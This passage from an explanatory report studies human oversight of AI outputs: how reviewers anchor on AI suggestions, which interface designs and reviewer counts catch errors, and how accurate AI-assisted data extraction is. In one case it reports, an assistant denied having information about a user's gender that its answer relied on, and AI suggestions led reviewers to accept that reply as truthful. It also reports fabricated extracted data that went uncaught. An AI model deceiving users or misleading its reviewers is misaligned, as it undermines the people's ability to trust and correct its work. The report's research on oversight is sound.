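The questions that Sonnet or Gemini got wrong on its own also don't exactly match the ones on which people received bad advice. On two of the eight datasets, for instance, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping people. On one of these, a set of factual questions, Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. On a set of questions about bias and fairness, both kinds of help raised accuracy by over 30 points. Sonnet gave only suggested answers and Gemini gave only subtasks, so the study can't show whether either format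 is safer than the other.

In some cases, Sonnet's suggestions misled reviewers. In one conversation, a user asked which statement about eating disorders fitted their demographic group, and the assistant picked an answer that assumed the user was male. When asked about the user's gender, the assistant said it had no such information. All three reviewers who worked alone recognised the deception. Two of the three who saw Sonnet's suggestions chose "truthful". The suggestions included a confident argument for that answer and a weaker one that the reply was deceptive.

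Offering alternative answers didn't solve the problem. When the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on questions about which of two replies a user preferred. They didn't know Sonnet's ranking, so they can't simply have followed it. Perhaps the wrong answers came with better arguments.

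Reviewers can also anchor on an intermediate step. One question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the interface showed reviewers only the subtasks. The three reviewers each started from a different fact Gemini had filled in, and each arrived at a different wrong director.

Reviewers also sometimes rely on the AI too little. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. Without help, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI gave every severe case a high probability, but seeing its output lowered the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate only slightly. Most of their errors were in an atypical form of the disease, and these persisted despite the AI's correct output.

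### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied which parts of an AI's help cause people to miss its errors. Crowd workers judged whether sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker had searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and given a verdict. Nine groups saw different selections or arrangements of this material, and a tenth worked without it. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. Its verdicts on those sentences were right 60.5% of the time.

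When the fact-checker's verdict was correct, people who saw only search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. People who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict together were right 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than people working alone when it was wrong. People who saw a verdict with a confidence score also did significantly worse when the verdict was wrong. Those who saw only the verdict seemed to do worse too, but the difference was not statistically significant.

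The quotations may have been safe because, when the fact-checker finds the right passage but misinterprets it, a person who sees only the passage can still interpret it correctly.

The benefit of quotations is less certain than the harm of verdicts. Of nine kinds of help, only quotations significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). If none of the nine had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of at least one result that strong. When Jain and colleagues repeated the quotation test, accuracy was slightly higher, but by then some of the people had more practice.

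With practice, people working alone became more accurate, judging 82.7% of all the sentences correctly in a later round, up from 75.1% in the first. Quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly, and the full output with its verdict and confidence score made people less accurate than working alone. An interface that helps new reviewers may therefore stop helping them, or start to reduce their accuracy, as they gain experience.

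Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on extracted data in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 members of the public to check 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about conservation research. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. Everyone saw the AI's answers. One group could also consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the last saw another AI's explanation of each answer.

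| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct verdict | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct verdicts | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Implied catch rate | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Implied false-alarm rate | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The differences in correct verdicts were not statistically significant, so someone who looked only at that row would choose the AI explanations because they were fastest. The last two rows can be calculated from the published averages. Correctly accepted answers count towards both the percentage of correct verdicts and the percentage of accepted answers, so subtracting the second from the first gives errors caught minus errors missed. In the explanation group, that difference is −5.7 points. Since 30% of answers were wrong, people caught errors in about 12% of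 answers and missed them in about 18%, a catch rate of 40%.

The three groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a signal detection d' between 1.8 and 2.0. The explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers. The criterion, c, was 1.2 with the explanations, compared with 0.3 with the full article and 0.1 with the paragraphs.

Whether that does harm depends on the AI's error rate. If the error rate were 5% instead of 30%, the catch and false-alarm rates stayed the same, and every false alarm turned a correct answer into a wrong one, review with the full article would leave 10% of answers wrong and review with explanations just under 5%. But if somebody rechecks each rejected answer, a false alarm only takes extra time, and the higher catch rates of the other groups would be more valuable.

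The experiment also tested explanations under unusually unfavorable conditions. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Its explanations sometimes disputed the answer anyway. An AI instructed to look for errors might have helped people catch more of them. Even so, many products ask a model to explain its own output, and these results suggest that such explanations can speed up a check by making it weaker.

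Short extracts have limits too. When an answer summarised several parts of an article, people judged it most accurately if they had the whole article. The difference was statistically significant compared with the explanation group but not with the paragraph group. Reviewers who are given extracts also need a way to open the full source.

### Judging first and seeing the AI second

Another remedy is to ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Psychologists call this a form of *cognitive forcing*, because it makes people think about the case before they can rely on the advice. The usual evidence for it is a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and two colleagues, which Jain and colleagues cite for the claim that such techniques can reduce over-reliance. The teaching experts in *EduPanel* also gave their own scores before seeing the AI's, and they kept them in most cases where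 the AI's score was a planted error.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging trial, in which 48 people classified 40 heart-sound recordings as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's recommendation before hearing each recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

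The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then made it progressively less accurate. It was correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Participants' accuracy after seeing its recommendations fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. They did worse than the AI alone in the first block, adding errors while it worked well, and they corrected only some of its errors once it failed.

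In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy equals the catch rate. It was 64.6% for people who saw the AI's answer first and 52.1% for people who judged first. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 2 percentage points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The trial doesn't establish that judging first makes people worse at catching errors, but it nearly rules out a useful improvement in that block.

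The judge-first group's accuracy before seeing the AI's answer did not fall significantly over the four blocks, but in the last three, their final answers were less accurate than their initial ones. Participants had often answered correctly at first and then switched to a wrong answer. In the last block, the researchers also paired each recording with a different recording's picture. Any confusion this caused can't easily explain the switches, because participants had the same mismatched material when they gave their initial answers.

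Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the judge-first group, confidence in the initial answers fell even though those answers were no less accurate, and it fell sooner than trust in the AI did. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. The decline was much steeper than in most real malfunctions, and participants could not see other information about the patient. A hospital's AI might fail more gradually, which would probably be harder to notice.

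These results suggest recording the reviewer's initial answer instead of relying on the reviewer to defend it. A company could then send every disagreement with the AI to another person, which would preserve the corrections that the heart-sound participants made and then abandoned. The record would also show how often reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's, which overall accuracy can't show. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision for this reason. In one test it describes, 20 operators scanned the same five patients and made the right recommendation about a biopsy 69.8% of the time before seeing the AI's result and 69.2% afterwards. These averages don't show whether the operators ignored the AI or made about as many harmful changes as helpful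 ones.

Reviewers who judge before seeing the AI's answer lose much of the time the AI was supposed to save. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz et al., 2025), two people checked a model's emotion labels for 40 short Polish texts. They then labelled texts without seeing the model's answers, which took about 50% longer. Their agreement was only slightly lower, so the researchers went back to showing the labels. The true time difference may be larger, because the blind round came second, when practice should have made the annotators faster. The test involved only two people, and the researchers published no figure for the drop in agreement, so it is weak evidence of how strongly the labels had influenced them.

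AI suggestions don't always save time. In an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, 410 crowd workers labelled quotations from community discussions using a long list of themes. The researchers had predicted that suggestions would save time, but they found no saving. On one set of 200 quotations, people took an average of 54 seconds per quotation without help, 78 seconds when the page listed GPT-4's suggested labels, and 66 seconds when it highlighted those labels in advance. The increase may be because people who saw suggestions also had to answer a question about how helpful they were.

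### Why agreement can overstate the AI's accuracy

Organisations often estimate an AI's accuracy from the share of its answers that reviewers leave unchanged. That share is 1 minus the override rate, and it exceeds the true accuracy by:

q(1 − s) − (1 − q)f

If the share of answers a reviewer accepts is used to estimate the AI's accuracy, every missed error counts as a correct answer and every false alarm counts as an error. With an AI error rate of 10%, the invoice reviewer, who catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 1% of correct entries, accepts 92.1% of entries, though only 90% are right. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who read the AI explanations accepted 86.5% of answers, though only about 70% were right.

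The estimate can also be too low. The group that saw three paragraphs accepted only 64.7% of answers, because its false alarms outnumbered its missed errors. But anchoring and automation bias raise the estimate, since they increase missed errors and reduce false alarms. An interface that encourages acceptance will therefore make the same AI look more accurate.

Raters may accept flawed answers even when their only task is to evaluate them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and others in which surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex cases, then saw experts' reference answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way, so the share of favourable ratings fell by about 5 percentage points. The reference answers may also have anchored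 the surgeons' judgment, so the revised ratings aren't necessarily correct.

The distortion is harder to see when more than one answer is defensible. Schroeder and colleagues had five people label each quotation and included a label in the reference standard if at least three of them chose it. Seeing a model's suggestions significantly changed which labels people chose. When the researchers scored the models against the standard built from those choices, the models' measured performance rose significantly, although their labels had not changed.

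Majority voting can amplify this effect. Suppose half of people would choose a label on their own. Without suggestions, a majority of five reviewers will choose it 50% of the time. If seeing the AI suggest it raises each person's chance of choosing it to 80%, a majority will choose it 94% of the time. Someone who saw only the final labels would think people almost always agreed with the AI, when people working alone would have been evenly split. The labels would also favour the model that made the suggestions over any other model scored against those labels.

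Anchoring could explain the agreement scores that Langner and colleagues published. On a coefficient equivalent to pairwise F1, the model scored 0.82 and 0.80 with the two annotators, while the annotators scored 0.79 with each other. Both annotators had apparently started from the model's labels for most of the texts, and two people who separately edit the same draft will tend to agree with the draft more than with each other. The scores therefore may not mean that the model labels emotions as well as a person does.

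Measuring the AI's agreement with people who haven't seen its answer avoids this problem, but their own mistakes then count against the AI. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time and a person who works alone is wrong 10% of the time, with independent mistakes, both will be right on only 85.5% of items. Someone has to check the disagreements against the source to see who was right. A company can limit the extra work by collecting blind judgements for only a random sample of items. If they take 50% longer, as in Langner and colleagues' test, using them for 5% of items adds only 2.5% to the total reviewing time, plus the time needed to settle the disagreements.

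## How many reviewers should check each item?

If one reviewer misses 30% of errors, a company can ask a second person to check the same outputs. When the two people's misses are unrelated, both miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of errors. In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same errors, especially if they have seen the same AI answer. If each misses a share m of the errors, and φ (phi) is the correlation between their misses, then:

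share missed by both = m² + φm(1 − m)

If each reviewer misses 30% of errors (m = 30%) and the correlation between their misses is φ = 0.3, both miss about 15% of errors. The second reviewer then catches about half of the errors the first missed, instead of the 70% expected if their misses were independent.

A company can estimate φ by giving both reviewers the same planted errors and counting how many both miss, but the estimate needs a lot of data. If both miss 15 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 9% to 23%. With m fixed at 30%, φ could then be anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. The correlation also affects capture-recapture, which estimates the number of undiscovered errors from the overlap between two reviewers' catches.

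Giving one reviewer twice as long might catch as many errors as adding a second reviewer. Under the search formula, a reviewer who misses 30% of errors would miss 9% with double the time, the same as two independent reviewers. The reason to add a second reviewer is therefore to catch errors that the first wouldn't recognise however long they looked.

### Rules for combining verdicts

With more than one reviewer, a company needs a rule for disagreements. It can change an output if either of two reviewers flags it, only if both do, or if at least two out of three do. It can also send disagreements to an adjudicator.

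Suppose every reviewer is like the one in the first invoice example, with a catch rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the same assumptions about repairs hold. The table shows how many of 1,000 outputs are wrong after review. The correlated columns assume a correlation of 0.3 between reviewers' misses and between their false alarms.

| Rule | q = 10%, independent | q = 10%, correlated | q = 1%, independent | q = 1%, correlated |
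|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| One reviewer | 39 | 39 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Either of two flags | 26.9 | 30.5 | 20.6 | 18.3 |
| Both of two flag | 51.1 | 47.5 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Majority of three | 21.9 | 32.5 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| Two, with a perfect adjudicator | 9.1 | 18.1 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

(For three reviewers, the correlation doesn't determine how often all three make the same mistake. These figures assume that the chance of a mistake varies between items according to a beta distribution, a common model for proportions.)

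Acting on either reviewer's flag raises the catch rate but nearly doubles the false-alarm rate, from 1% to 1.99% if the false alarms are independent. This is worthwhile when the AI gets 10% of outputs wrong, but when it gets 1% wrong, the same rule leaves about twice as many errors as no review at all. Requiring both reviewers to flag an output does worse than a single reviewer when the AI's error rate is 10%, but it halves the errors when the rate is 1% if the reviewers are independent.

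Correlation between reviewers' mistakes can also change which rule is best. At an AI error rate of 10%, a majority vote of three independent reviewers leaves fewer errors than using two reviewers and acting when either flags an item. When the reviewers' mistakes are correlated, the vote leaves slightly more errors, despite taking 50% more work.

Adjudication can save much of that work. If the adjudicator is a third reviewer of the same ability who judges independently, the result is the same as a majority vote. But at an AI error rate of 10%, independent reviewers disagree on only about 60 of the 1,000 outputs, so adjudication takes about 2,060 readings instead of 3,000. A perfect adjudicator would do much better than a vote, and nearly all the remaining errors would be ones that both reviewers had accepted. Real adjudicators are less reliable, especially because disputed items are likely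 to be hard.

### When a majority vote helps

If three people each choose the right one of two answers with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, a majority is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three reviewers judge an item independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, majority voting lowers accuracy to about 35%.

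For the same average accuracy, say 80%, a majority vote helps less when some items are harder than others. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) gives the extreme case, in which everyone is right on some items and wrong on the rest, so voting changes nothing. In a milder case, people are right 95% of the time on half of the items and 65% of the time on the other half. The average is still 80%, and a majority of three is right 85.6% of the time. If accuracy is 95% on three-quarters of the items and 35% on the rest, the average is also 80%, but voting raises it only to 81.5% because it makes answers to the harder items less accurate.

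The study of AI oversight tasks by Shi and colleagues shows how much the benefit varies. These are the results for people working without AI help:

| Task | Individual accuracy | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Is this household-robot task safe to carry out? | 82.9% | 84.7% |
| Is this AI message deceptive? | 45.8% | 46.9% |
| Factual questions | 71.2% | 80.4% |
| Questions about cultures | 60.2% | 71.0% |

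If people's mistakes on the robot tasks had been independent, the committees would have been about 92% accurate. Under the beta model used above, a correlation of about 0.5 between people's mistakes would explain the actual result. This estimate is rough because the confidence interval for committee accuracy runs from 82% to 88%.

The gains are probably larger on the factual and cultural questions because these have many possible answers. Each cultural question, for example, required four true-or-false judgements, which allow 16 combinations. Two people who are wrong will often give different wrong answers, so they can't outvote a correct one as easily. But several people can still choose the same obvious default. On some logic puzzles, the researchers' rule for choosing between human and AI answers selected a wrong human answer over a correct one from Claude Sonnet or Gemini. In 11 of 12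 such cases, the human answer was "unknown, unknown, unknown", given by two of the three people.

### More items or more reviewers per item?

With a fixed budget, checking each item more often means checking fewer items. Suppose a company has 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and can afford 1,000 readings. Reading every output once catches 70 errors, while two independent readings of half the outputs catch about 45. If the company could afford more readings, a second reading of every output would catch another 21 errors, and a third about 6. As with checking time, it makes sense to check everything once before repeating any checks, unless someone can tell which outputs are more likely to be wrong or would do more harm.

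The best number of reviewers per item may be different when people check outputs to evaluate an AI system rather than to correct individual outputs. Dorner and Hardt prove that, under fairly general conditions and with a large enough budget, collecting one label per item is the best way to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate. Their result applies to classifiers that assign one of two labels, and it requires each human label to be more likely right than wrong.

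Mistakes in the human labels make the gap between the classifiers look smaller. If the labels are 80% accurate and their errors are independent of the classifiers', a real gap of 5 percentage points appears as about 3 points. Taking a majority of three labels raises the apparent gap to almost 4 points, a factor of 1.32, and can never raise it by more than a factor of 1.5. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many items helps more, because it reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The researchers also compared exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings in smaller samples, and one label per item was consistently best.

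The result can fail if human mistakes systematically favour the worse classifier, if voting improves the labels mainly where that helps the better one, or if new items are expensive. The cost of items also matters when estimating an average. If c is the cost of preparing an item divided by the cost of a rating, and v is the variance between ratings of the same item divided by the variance between items, the most precise average for a given budget comes from about √(cv) ratings per item. For example, four ratings per item is best when an item costs eight times as much as a rating and v is 2, while one is enough when items are nearly free.

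Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached a similar conclusion about ranking translation systems. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese systems, and three of them rated each system's version of each of 181 documents. The researchers repeatedly drew subsets of these ratings to simulate smaller studies. They measured how often one simulated study matched the direction of every significant difference found in another.

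For the same number of ratings, one rating per document consistently produced more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. English-German rankings were also about twice as stable when the same person rated every system's version of a document as when any rater could rate any version. With one person rating every version, a harsh rater lowers every system's score instead of only a few. The study had at most three ratings per item, all from experts, and it tested the stability of rankings, not the accuracy of any system's score.

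Other research favours many more raters because, when people legitimately disagree, the evaluator may want to measure the spread of their answers. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* explains that most raters can label each of two comments "toxic", but with a much larger majority for one than for the other. A single rating per comment can't show that difference.

In *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues simulated comparisons between a model that answered like the human raters and a slightly worse one, using datasets on topics such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. On every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to distinguish the models by at least one metric. The smallest sufficient budget almost always used more than 10 ratings per item, and metrics that compare the whole spread of answers benefited most from additional raters. *How Many Ratings per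 Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can help, even though the same budget then covers far fewer items.

Studying disagreement doesn't always require large panels. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three collections of emotion labels to study how well a few people's labels predict those of a whole panel. A second additional label on an item reduced the prediction error by only 32% to 38% as much as the first. In a simulation with 15 combinations of settings, spreading labels across items did better every time than concentrating them on fewer items, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. The aim was to cover many items reasonably well, whereas the studies that favour large panels were designed to detect a difference between two models.

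### Why one person's verdicts are not independent

A strict reviewer is strict on every item, so 200 verdicts from one person contain less information about reviewers in general than one verdict from each of 200 people. Verdicts on the same item are related too, so a confidence interval that treats all verdicts as independent will usually be too narrow.

Suppose reviewers are right 80% of the time, and a study collects 1,000 verdicts. Treating the verdicts as independent gives a 95% margin of error of ±2.5 percentage points. Now suppose the correlation is 0.05 between two verdicts from the same person and 0.25 between two verdicts on the same item. The variance formula applied earlier to the *EduPanel* experts then gives much wider margins:

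| Who gives the 1,000 verdicts | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 5 reviewers, all on the same 200 items | ±8.6 points |
| 5 reviewers, each on a different 200 items | ±8.2 points |
| 20 reviewers, all on the same 50 items | ±7.1 points |
| 20 reviewers, each on a different 50 items | ±4.6 points |

The total number of reviewers is therefore a separate choice from the number per item. The most precise design in the table has one reviewer per item but 20 in total. With five reviewers in total, the margin of error would be nearly 8 points even with unlimited items.

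An analyst who doesn't know these correlations can resample the data. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analyses a method that draws reviewers and items at random, allowing repeats, and keeps the drawn reviewers' verdicts on the drawn items. If the draw includes a reviewer twice and an item three times, that reviewer's verdict on that item counts six times (*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects*, 2018). The analyst recalculates the accuracy, repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results.

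Resampling individual verdicts instead can give a variance that is far too small. For a dataset of over 100 million Netflix film ratings, Owen's figures imply that it would understate the variance due to differences between customers by a factor of about 646. No resampling method is exact for data of this kind, but *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) notes that resampling both reviewers and items usually gives a variance that is slightly too large. That result is for large datasets, so with only five reviewers the interval may still be too narrow.

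For factual questions with Claude Sonnet's suggestions, Shi and colleagues resampled only the questions to get an interval of 47% to 60% for the accuracy of three-person committees. For the accuracy of individuals, they resampled both people and questions and got 36% to 60%. Individual and committee accuracy are different quantities, but much of the extra width probably comes from differences between the 30 participants.

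The same dependence affects how many raters a study needs. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, compared two ways of simulating an evaluation. One drew raters separately for each item, as if nobody had rated more than one. The other kept each rater's answers together across items. The table shows the smallest budget that reliably distinguished a model from a version with 30% of its answers randomly altered, and the best number of ratings per item at that budget:

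| Dataset and metric | Raters drawn separately for each item | Raters tracked across items |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety, spread of answers | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| Toxic comments, spread of answers | 500 ratings, 9 per item | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item |
| Chatbot safety, majority label | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item |
| Toxic comments, majority label | 500 ratings, 1 per item | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item |

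Tracking raters increased the number of raters needed per item when the metric compared the full spread of answers. For majority labels, that number stayed the same, though the toxicity dataset needed five times as many ratings in total. The numbers are approximate because the simulations tested only a few panel sizes above 10 and none above 100.

These results don't contradict the translation study. Riley and colleagues wanted a stable ranking based on average scores, and rating a wider range of documents helped more with that than rating each document twice. The researchers who recommend large panels mostly wanted to reproduce the spread of people's opinions. An invoice total normally has one right answer, so a company that checks invoices has little reason to put 100 people on each one. But it should still avoid judging its review process by the work of two or three people.

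### Comparing panels of different sizes

Larger panels tend to vote more accurately, so comparing panels of different sizes can be misleading. If reviewers are each right 70% of the time on questions with two answers, and their mistakes are independent, the majority vote is right 78% of the time for a panel of three and 87% for a panel of seven. A researcher might attribute the 9-point gap to a difference in working conditions even though the individual reviewers were equally accurate.

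Shi and colleagues found this problem in their own data. Ratings collected before they built their platform had no label for the kind of AI help, so the software counted them all as unassisted. As a result, unassisted panels averaged 7.26 ratings per factual question, compared with about 3.15 for assisted panels. The researchers report that the unassisted group looked better only because more people had voted, which reversed the apparent effect of assistance. They removed the old ratings from all eight datasets.

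But panel size may not explain the whole gap on the factual questions. In the corrected results for the test questions, unassisted committees still did slightly better than those with Gemini's subtasks (80.4% against 76.7%) and far better than those with Sonnet's suggestions.

A second mistake made assistance look more helpful than it was. On the cultural questions, the software accepted answers only in a strict format, such as "1: TRUE", and silently discarded the rest. This removed 25.8% of unassisted ratings but only 0.08% of ratings from people who used Gemini's subtasks. Unassisted people had typed variations such as "1. TRUE", while the subtask interface restricted what people could type. Most of the subtasks' apparent advantage came from the smaller unassisted panels. More flexible software recovered 1,376 of the 11,043 ratings and brought every group back to three ratings per question.

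Researchers can avoid both problems by counting the usable ratings in each group before comparing votes. If the numbers differ, they can randomly select the same number of ratings per question from each group, or compare individuals' average accuracy, which doesn't rise just because more people take part.

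## How accurate is AI-extracted data after a person has checked it?

A company choosing between workflows may care more about the accuracy of the finished data than about the share of AI errors a reviewer catches. Some researchers have measured this accuracy by giving similar documents to people who check an AI's extractions and to people who work without AI, then scoring both sets of data. AI with a human check has usually matched or beaten people alone, with gains of zero to about 15 percentage points.

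### Replacing one of two people

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, ran their comparison inside six systematic reviews that were under way at the time, on topics from bereavement care to nerve blocks after heart surgery. Two teams each extracted 9,341 data elements from 63 studies. In the first team, one person extracted the data and another checked it. In the second, the AI model Claude extracted the data and a person checked it. The AI therefore replaced one of two people, and "people only" in this table means a pair:

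| | AI with a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The error types and times come from Gartlehner (2025), a talk on the full data in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*. A major error is one that could lead to wrong conclusions if left uncorrected. Omissions made up about 60% of the errors in both workflows. Fabricated data was the only type of error more common with AI, at about 75 elements compared with 47, and all 75 remained after a person had checked the data.

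*Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024), an earlier version of the talk, explains how the researchers built the reference standard. Adjudicators compared the two finished datasets without knowing which team had produced which. Where the datasets differed, one adjudicator went back to the paper and decided who was wrong, a second reviewed those decisions, and a third settled any dispute. The standard was the people-only data, corrected wherever the adjudicators found errors. The adjudicators had therefore seen the AI-assisted data, though unlabeled, when they made the standard. They checked only the differences, so any error the two datasets shared was not counted.

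The teams' data differed on 22.8% of elements, but their error rates add up to only 20.0%, so the adjudicators must have decided that neither team was wrong on at least 2.8% of elements, or about 260. Gartlehner gives the example of one team extracting results for all patients assigned to a treatment and the other extracting results only for those who followed the protocol.

Gartlehner and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 99.2% for the AI-assisted data, but more than one recorded value in 100 was wrong. Misplaced, miscalculated and fabricated values together made up 3.3% of elements. If all of these counted against the positive predictive value, it could be at most 91.0 / (91.0 + 3.3), or 96.5%. The researchers must therefore have counted some wrong values as misses, which lower sensitivity (89.4%) instead.

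The 2-point gain in accuracy is also less certain than the published 95% confidence intervals imply. The intervals, 90.4% to 91.6% with AI and 88.3% to 89.6% without it, don't overlap, but they are about as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 elements were independent. The average study supplied almost 150 elements, and one of the six reviews supplied over a third of the total. If errors within a study had a correlation of 0.05, the intervals would be nearly three times as wide and would overlap. Error rates also differed much more between reviews than between workflows. In interim results, they were 5.5% with AI and 6.5% without it in one review, and 13.6% and 15.4% in another.

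The evidence that AI assistance saves time is more convincing. The AI-assisted team was faster in five of the six reviews, but in the one on nerve blocks its median time was 85 minutes per study, compared with 60 for the people-only team.

### Newer models still leave things out

Gartlehner and colleagues used Claude 2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, which were several generations old by late 2026. More recent studies have mostly tested models without a human check. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on extracting 48 fields from each of eight papers on repeat knee-ligament surgery in young people. Both models were fully correct on 315 of the 384 fields (82%). Most of the other answers were incomplete, such as a mean without its range.

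Two medical students independently extracted the data for the reference standard and resolved their differences, and an orthopaedic resident verified the result. The same resident then graded the models and was not blinded to their outputs. These scores aren't comparable with the 91.0% above because the grading was strict, with a missing range counted as an error even if the mean was right.

Vivekanantha and colleagues say that at least one of the two models was fully correct on 365 fields (95.1%), and they recommend using the pair as a first pass before human verification. Their table adds up to only 339 fields (88.3%). The difference matters if a reviewer checks only the fields where the models disagree. By the paper's count of agreements, the models gave the same incomplete answer on about 27 fields, which that reviewer would never see.

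*What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025) found a similar pattern in three other models, which were usually right about what they extracted but left out a lot of key information. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI tool's extraction of data on the costs of pancreatic cancer with a review that people had done without AI. Before correction, errors were about as common as omissions: 72.9% of the extractions were right, 13.4% were wrong, and 13.2% were incomplete or missing. For costs alone, 25.4% were wrong.

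Even two independent extractions may leave omissions that nobody can count. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026) compares machine transcriptions of old printed directories with a version that typists entered twice. Any entry missing from both versions is absent from the comparison, so the reported recall is the share of the typists' entries that the machine found, not the share of all printed entries.

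### Where the answer is buried in a long file

AI assistance produced larger gains when people had to search through many pages. *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool based on GPT-4o on the records of 91 patients who had received a replacement eye lens. The average patient had 64 documents. A clinician working by hand was right 82.3% of the time and took 25.2 minutes per patient. A clinician who had the tool's output was right 97.1% of the time and took 8.8 minutes. The tool alone was right 94.3% of the time.

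Three experienced clinical reviewers extracted the values by hand and agreed on the reference standard. It is unclear from the paper's description of the standard whether they had seen the tool's output. The tool performed best relative to people when a patient had made many visits after surgery, or when a complication appeared only as a passing remark such as "trace" inflammation. But its developers had trained it partly on the institution's surgical notes for the same kind of operation in overlapping years. If those notes included some of the test patients' notes, the tool's measured accuracy would be too high.

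The comparison of court reviewers is better controlled. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a US court can rule for the plaintiff by default, but must first check the paperwork. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 66 law students to check debt-collection cases with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The assistant indicated whether a case met each of seven requirements and highlighted its evidence in the court files. The reference standard was the majority verdict of three research assistants, who judged every case independently using written guidelines. The described procedure didn't include showing them the AI's recommendations.

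Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points with the assistant, from about 88% to 94%, which is the 6.0% relative increase reported as the headline result for students. Average time per requirement fell by 25.9%, or about 13 seconds.

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with AI | AI alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date is proven and recent enough | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
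| Balance at write-off is proven | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's address is proven | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Chain of owners of the debt is proven | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Agreement to the debt is on file | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| Valid sworn declaration is on file | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

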